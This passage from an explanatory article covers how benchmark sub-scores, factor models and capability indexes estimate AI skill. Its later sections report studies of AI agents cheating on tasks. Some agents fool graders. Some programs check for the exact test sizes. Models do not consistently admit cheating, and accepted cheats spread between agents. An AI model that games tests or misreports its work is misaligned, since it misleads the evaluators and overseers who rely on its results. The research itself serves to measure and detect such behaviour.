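The correlation also doesn't show whether the skill estimates add anything to ordinary sub-scores. Arda and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a skill estimate predicts accuracy on new items that need the skill, after accounting for simpler scores. The remaining correlation was 0.35 after accounting for overall accuracy, 0.14 after accounting for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and 0.02 after accounting for accuracy on 38 subtasks. The skill estimates therefore contain information that overall accuracy doesn't, but nearly all of it was already in the sub-scores.

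The profiles can still be useful. When the researchers used them to pick a language model for each question, the chosen model was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest single model. The profiles also improve score estimates from small tests. With 100 random answers from a new model, SkillEval's estimates of its benchmark scores were off by 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 10.7 points for simply counting correct answers. With 500 answers, the errors were 4.9 and 5.2 points, so the benefit had almost disappeared.

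### One scale for many benchmarks

Developers rarely test old and new models on the same benchmarks, because the new models would score near 100% on the old tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by applying the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has one difficulty and one discrimination, which the formula uses to predict a model's score. Researchers can then compare two models that share no benchmarks through other models that share some with each.

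The estimates use 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, although the formula doesn't use dates.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The researchers call this pattern weak evidence of specialization, so treating the gaps as luck could be a mistake.

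The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain because most models score close to zero on them. We can tell from such scores that a benchmark is much too hard for those models, but not by how much. The researchers think their method probably overestimates these difficulties.

Epoch AI, the research organization behind most of this work, now publishes a continuing version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same formula but is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Raw scores are hard to compare between benchmarks. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index adds 20 percentage points to the expected score on the benchmark WeirdML but 47 points on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has a much higher discrimination.

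The index differs from the original paper mainly in how it handles uncertainty. The original paper drew its error bars by moving one model's capability until the overall fit became 5% worse, which does not correspond to any particular probability. The index uses Bayesian statistics to calculate a range of plausible values for each model, reported as a 90% interval. It also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so a single erratic test has less influence. The two models that define the scale have no intervals because every other model's uncertainty is measured relative to them.

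The choice of scores can also introduce error. According to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, Epoch uses each model's best score on each benchmark. The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If a model had four equally good settings and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best of the four would exceed the true value by about 2 points on average. A model with more scores to choose from would therefore gain an advantage unrelated to skill.

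The post extends the index from one ability to four, partly to include people. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can fit both. The version with four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than the version with one.

### Real skills or summaries of the sample

Whether factors such as these are real skills matters most when someone uses them to predict performance on a new kind of task. If mathematics is a skill that models have to different degrees, a model with a high estimate should also do well on mathematical work outside the benchmarks. There is less reason to expect this if the factor only summarizes how 60 models did on 44 tasks.

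The main argument that the estimated abilities are real is that they behave like skills, reappearing when researchers remove some of the models and responding differently to different kinds of training. Cai and colleagues found that the chat versions of the Yi-1.5 models were clearly better at following instructions than the base versions, but about the same on the other three abilities. Arda and colleagues compared 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and likewise found the largest gains on the skills associated with IFEval.

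This evidence is weaker than it looks because both studies use IFEval to define instruction following. An improvement limited to IFEval-style questions would produce the same result.

One argument for treating factors as summaries is mathematical: many sets of factors fit the same scores equally well. Suppose a model has 3 units of mathematical skill and 1 of language skill. An analyst could also say that it has an overall skill of 2 and leans toward mathematics by 1. Both descriptions give the same predictions, so the scores cannot show which pair of factors is real.

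This happened with the four-ability index. Its creators had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations, and repeated runs settled on two different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on one set only after the creators assumed that human experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. These assumptions also improved the predictions, but only by about a tenth of the total gain over using a single ability. Good predictions can therefore be evidence that there are several abilities without showing what those abilities are.

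Factors also depend on which models have results on which benchmarks. One of the four abilities, Legacy QA, is based mainly on older question-answering benchmarks, and the ones that define it most clearly have no results from models released after mid-2024. Legacy QA may therefore reflect when developers used those benchmarks as much as what the models can do.

A factor also describes only differences between the models in the sample. If every model could spell perfectly, no spelling factor would appear, although spelling would still be a skill. And if developers who invest heavily in mathematics also invest heavily in science, scores in the two subjects will rise together even if learning one doesn't help with the other. Arda and colleagues found signs that relationships between skills depend on the sample. They looked for pairs of skills in which mastering one usually went with mastering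 the other. For any two model families, at most 31% of the pairs found in at least one family were found in both.

Even the number of factors varies between studies, which have used one, four, eight or 100. Maimon and colleagues describe their eight factors as a compromise between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and do not claim that this is the correct number. Hofmann and colleagues also tried several abilities but got better results with one per benchmark.

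Experiments could settle more of this than further leaderboard analysis. A developer could train a model on one of the tasks that load on a factor and see whether the model improves on the others. If it did, the tasks would probably share a skill. If it improved only on the trained task, the factor would only summarize past scores.

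## Errors that sub-scores share with the headline, and how to test an estimate

In the earlier three-topic example, a model scored 80% in algebra, 60% in geometry and 65% in number theory. Suppose its underlying skill is really 75%, 55% and 60%, because something inflates every sub-score by 5 points. Weighting the topics by their number of items gives 70% instead of 65%, and equal weights give 68.3% instead of 63.3%. Any other weights that add up to 1 give the same error:

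weighted average of (skill + 5) = weighted average of skill + 5

Changing the weights on the sub-scores can help if some are more inflated than others. If only algebra were inflated, leaving it out would remove the error, but the analyst couldn't tell from the scores alone that algebra was the problem.

Shrinkage doesn't solve the problem either. If every model's score is 5 points too high, the group average is too, so the whole error remains. If only one model's score is 5 points too high and the reliability is 0.60, shrinkage removes 2 of those points, but it would also take 2 points from a model that really was 5 points better. Multiplying stage success rates can increase the error. Four stages with a true success rate of 70% each give 24% for the whole task, but if each stage measures 75%, the product is 32%.

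### Test items in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its items were in the model's training data. Suppose a model has memorized a tenth of the items and gets 70% of the rest right. Its score is then 73%. If the memorized items are spread evenly over the topics, every sub-score rises too.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) cites leakage into training data and flawed tests, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Leakage raises scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them. These errors can partly cancel, so a believable score may still contain both.

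Contamination can be accidental. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, call it "basically inevitable", because training sets are too large for developers to clean thoroughly. They also describe a shared error that lowers scores. A model that struggles to produce a benchmark's required data format may seem to lack many unrelated abilities. They suggest testing separately whether the model can produce the format, which gives the analyst information the other sub-scores don't contain.

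Training on similar questions can also give a model an advantage, even if it has never seen the test items. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. If model A scores 70% and model B 66%, but after identical training A scores 72% and B 76%, A's original lead probably came from better preparation for the test.

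The proposal has some experimental support. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the extra training data with reinforcement learning at test time. Before this step, models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of math problems. Afterwards the rankings were much more similar, as they should be if both benchmarks measure mathematical skill and differences in preparation had distorted the results.

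Equal training has limits, though. A model that has memorized the answers will still know them afterwards. An outside evaluator often can't retrain a model whose developer keeps it private. The result also measures a model's performance after extra training, while most users want to know how well the released version works.

### Optimizing for known benchmarks

Developers also choose what to improve partly based on which benchmarks people will judge them on. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat this as a game between a benchmark designer and a lab. The designer announces how much each item counts toward the score. The lab then divides its effort according to how much each item counts and how hard it is to improve. If algebra and geometry are equally hard to improve but algebra has twice the weight, the lab puts twice as much effort into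 algebra.

For a single skill, the designer's best weight is

weight = w × x / (x + r × s)

Here w is the value of the skill to society, x is how easily effort improves the skill, s is the variance of the noise in its score, and r is how strongly the lab dislikes risk. With w = 1, r = 1 and x = 4, the best weight is 0.8 if s is 1 and 0.5 if s is 4. The fraction has the same form as the reliability in Kelley's formula, where a noisy score gets less weight because it is weak evidence. Here it gets less weight because a cautious lab is reluctant to invest in an unpredictable result.

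Haupt and colleagues also estimated the most efficient way to improve on each item in OLMES, a collection that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. It was fine-tuning on example answers for half of the items, reinforcement learning for a third, and more pretraining for only 14%. These estimates come from models with four billion parameters, so they may not apply to leading models. In the game, the gains on each item are real. The harm comes from neglecting skills that the benchmark omits or underweights, and no combination of its sub-scores can measure that neglect.

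*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which providers follow 13 benchmarks that give more weight to reasoning and coding than users do. If the imbalance is stable, the gap between scores and users' needs becomes predictable instead of random. This result follows largely from the simulation's assumptions, but it shows why averaging more benchmarks of the same kind may not reduce the gap.

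Optimization can also raise scores without a matching improvement in general performance. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips, and a program replaced the previous best version only if it scored higher on a fixed set of configurations. Although nobody told the models to game the test, some programs checked for the exact sizes in the test and ran carefully tuned code for those, with slow or wrong code for everything else. Every sub-score from the original configurations would have looked good. The researchers looked for this problem using a configuration that had played no part in the search.

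Sub-scores reported for one model may come from different models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Combining such scores would not estimate the skill of any single model.

Newer tests can raise doubts about older results. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from the company behind the coding agent Devin, compares its SWE-2 model with others:

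| Benchmark | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

SWE-2 leads Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the average of the first three benchmarks, but it has less than half of Fable's score on Terminal-Bench 4, which is newer. We would expect this pattern from a model tuned to the older tests, but it doesn't prove that SWE-2 was tuned this way. Scores above 90% leave little room to tell strong models apart, and Terminal-Bench 4 may require skills that the other tests don't.

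### Cheating on tasks

An agent can also pass a task by fooling the grader or breaking the rules, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

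| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top is uncertain. The gap between these models and the bottom two is far too large to be noise.

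The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 in cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, with 475 runs per model. The standard error of each rate is about 1.5 points, so the two OpenAI models' rates are hard to tell apart. An analyst can't correct a capability score by subtracting these rates, because a model may cheat more or less often on other tasks.

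Measuring how much cheating inflates a score requires examining the runs. Kouremetis (2026) did this in *Every Model Cheats* for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models' average pass rate was 41.5%, which fell to 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were removed. The inflation was much larger for some models than for others, so it could change their ranking as well as their scores.

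The lower figure may understate skill, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Stronger warnings against cheating would help with this problem. They reduced attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some models still cheated under the strictest instructions.

Asking the models afterwards whether they cheated is not reliable. The AI Security Institute found that the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

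Cheating on one task can also spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 70% cheated when they moved to a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record. When agents work in teams, one accepted cheat could therefore inflate the scores on several tasks, and adding more tasks would not average out the error.

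### Parts of the goal that the tests leave out

Even when a model passes a benchmark task legitimately, its work may not be usable. Software maintainers usually want clear code, documentation and tests as well as a working solution before they merge a change, but many benchmarks check only whether the code works.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, examined this gap in its August 2025 *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

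Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. If half of all passing changes were mergeable, all four would still be unmergeable about 6% of the time, so the result is weaker evidence than "none were mergeable" makes it sound. METR estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, compared with the 1.3 hours the original tasks took on average. The agent had done useful work that a pass-or-fail judgment of mergeability would not count.

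A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), gives a better idea of the gap. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models on 95 tasks, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. Their judgments were noisy, and they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

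After this adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 points lower than the automated test results, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. GPT-5 was notably weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, so the tests overstated some models' performance more than others'. METR notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback. The gap therefore reflects how useful their first attempts are, and better instructions might close much of it.

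Reweighting the test results would not have revealed any of this, because the tests did not measure documentation or style. The remedy is to measure what the tests miss, and FrontierCode is Cognition's attempt to do this. Its central question, according to Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Introducing FrontierCode*, is whether a maintainer would merge the change. Maintainers write the grading criteria for each task.

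In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the second version, the best in its comparison. This score is not a merge rate, because, as Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explains, a solution gets zero if it fails any blocking criterion and otherwise gets a weighted total of its marks. The share of solutions that cleared the blocking criteria could be anywhere from 49.1%, if they all got full marks, to 100%, if they averaged 49.1% of the marks.

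Claude 3.7 Sonnet's zero and Fable 5.2's 49.1% come from different tasks and grading rules, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. But Fable's result shows that models can now meet many of the demands that ordinary tests leave out.

Developers can still optimize for a benchmark that measures more of the goal. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0 of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and from third of six models to last. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and higher standards, which may have exposed a real weakness in SWE-2, but version 1.1 may also have suited it unusually well.

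### Testing an estimate on new results

Someone who proposes a formula for estimating stable capability from sub-scores can test it in four steps:

1. Write down the formula, including how it will choose its weights, before seeing the results it has to predict.
2. Fit the weights on some of the items or models.
3. Predict results that played no part in the fitting.
4. Compare the errors with those of simpler estimates.

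Choosing the formula in advance matters because luck can make a useless one look good. If an analyst tries 20 useless formulas, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work.

What the test can reveal depends on the new results:

| New results | Errors they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Later runs of the same items | Run noise |
| Fresh items of the same kind | Run noise, item noise and memorized answers |
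| Newly released benchmarks | All of these, and tuning to particular benchmarks |
| Results outside benchmarks, such as maintainers' decisions | All of these, and biases that benchmarks share |

New results contain noise too. If a model scores 70% on 500 items and an analyst uses that score to predict its result on 500 new ones, the typical error is 2.9 points, even without any bias. A perfect estimate of the model's underlying skill would still miss by 2.05 points. A better formula could therefore reduce the typical error in this example by at most 0.85 points. Detecting such a small improvement requires many models, just as the small advantage of second-order wins was hard to establish from 150 pairs of baseball seasons.

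A formula based on sub-scores should be tested against both the raw headline score and a headline score shrunk toward the average. Shrinkage alone could let the formula beat the raw score, even if the sub-scores added nothing. Release date is another useful comparison because newer models tend to do better. A formula that orders models no better than their release dates do has added little.

### How much a name can predict

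A much stronger baseline needs no results from the benchmark. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, a few public facts about it and some sample questions from a benchmark. Claude then estimated what share of the questions the system would get right.

The researchers measured how much of the true difference between systems these estimates explained:

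share explained = 1 − variance of the errors / (reliability × variance of the measured accuracies)

The measure excludes the average error, so estimates can score well by getting the order and spacing of the systems right, even if they are all too high. Multiplying by reliability removes the part of the differences that is noise. On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, the share was between 50% and 89%.

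Given two systems, the three language models tested picked the higher scorer 77% to 80% of the time. Always choosing the newer system was right 64% of the time. Nearly all of the models' knowledge came from the systems' names. In a separate comparison, Claude was right 81.7% of the time with only the names and 82.0% with the full descriptions.

Shan and colleagues combined such an estimate with a system's own answers by counting it as four answers:

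prediction = (number right + 4 × m) / (number of answers + 4)

Here m is the language model's estimate after moving it a quarter of the way toward 50%. If Claude expects 80%, m is 72.5%. If the system then gets two of its first four questions right, the prediction is (2 + 4 × 0.725) / 8, or about 61%. After 50 answers, the estimate's weight in the prediction is only 4/54, or about 7%. A system's name can therefore be about as informative as a sub-score based on five items, but not one based on 50.

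The researchers also entered their method in a competition with hidden benchmarks. In trial runs covering 39 cases, the probabilities it predicted before the first answer had an average squared error of 0.199, compared with 0.250 for always predicting 50%.

Some of this success may come from memory, since the benchmarks and systems in the main results all predate Claude's training cutoff and it may have read some of the scores. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, Claude ordered pairs correctly only 2 percentage points more often than release dates did, with a 90% interval from −1 to +6. An older model, GPT-4.1, did 21 points better than release dates before its cutoff and 4 points worse than them after it. A forecast tested only on old benchmarks can therefore look much better than it is, for the same reason a contaminated model can.

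For systems released after the cutoff, published scores on other benchmarks were the best guide, ordering 83% of pairs correctly. A formula based on sub-scores should also have to beat those scores, since anyone can look them up.

### When a shared bias helps the prediction

An estimate that predicts scores on a new benchmark may still not measure skill. If every model's scores are 5 points too high on both the old and new benchmarks, the error won't make the prediction any worse. A bias that differs between models can even improve the prediction, for example when some developers train heavily for benchmark-style questions and so inflate their models' scores on both benchmarks.

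Suppose that, across a group of models, real skill has a standard deviation of 8 points and a bias shared by all benchmarks has a standard deviation of 6 points. Each benchmark also adds its own noise, with a variance of 20, and skill, bias and noise are independent. The table compares the raw score from one benchmark with the same score after the bias is removed.

| Estimate | Correlation with another benchmark's scores | Correlation with real skill |
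|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Score without the bias | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The corrected score is the better measure of skill, but it predicts the other benchmark less well because that benchmark still contains the bias. An analyst who judged the two scores only by that prediction would choose the wrong one. Third-order wins, which remove the effect of the schedule, had a similar disadvantage in predicting baseball teams' records.

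The test therefore needs at least one target that is free of the suspected bias. If we suspect cheating, the estimate should predict pass rates after someone has checked the runs. If we suspect that tests ignore code quality, it should predict maintainers' decisions about whether to accept the code. Such targets are expensive and also noisy. METR's maintainers, for example, turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.
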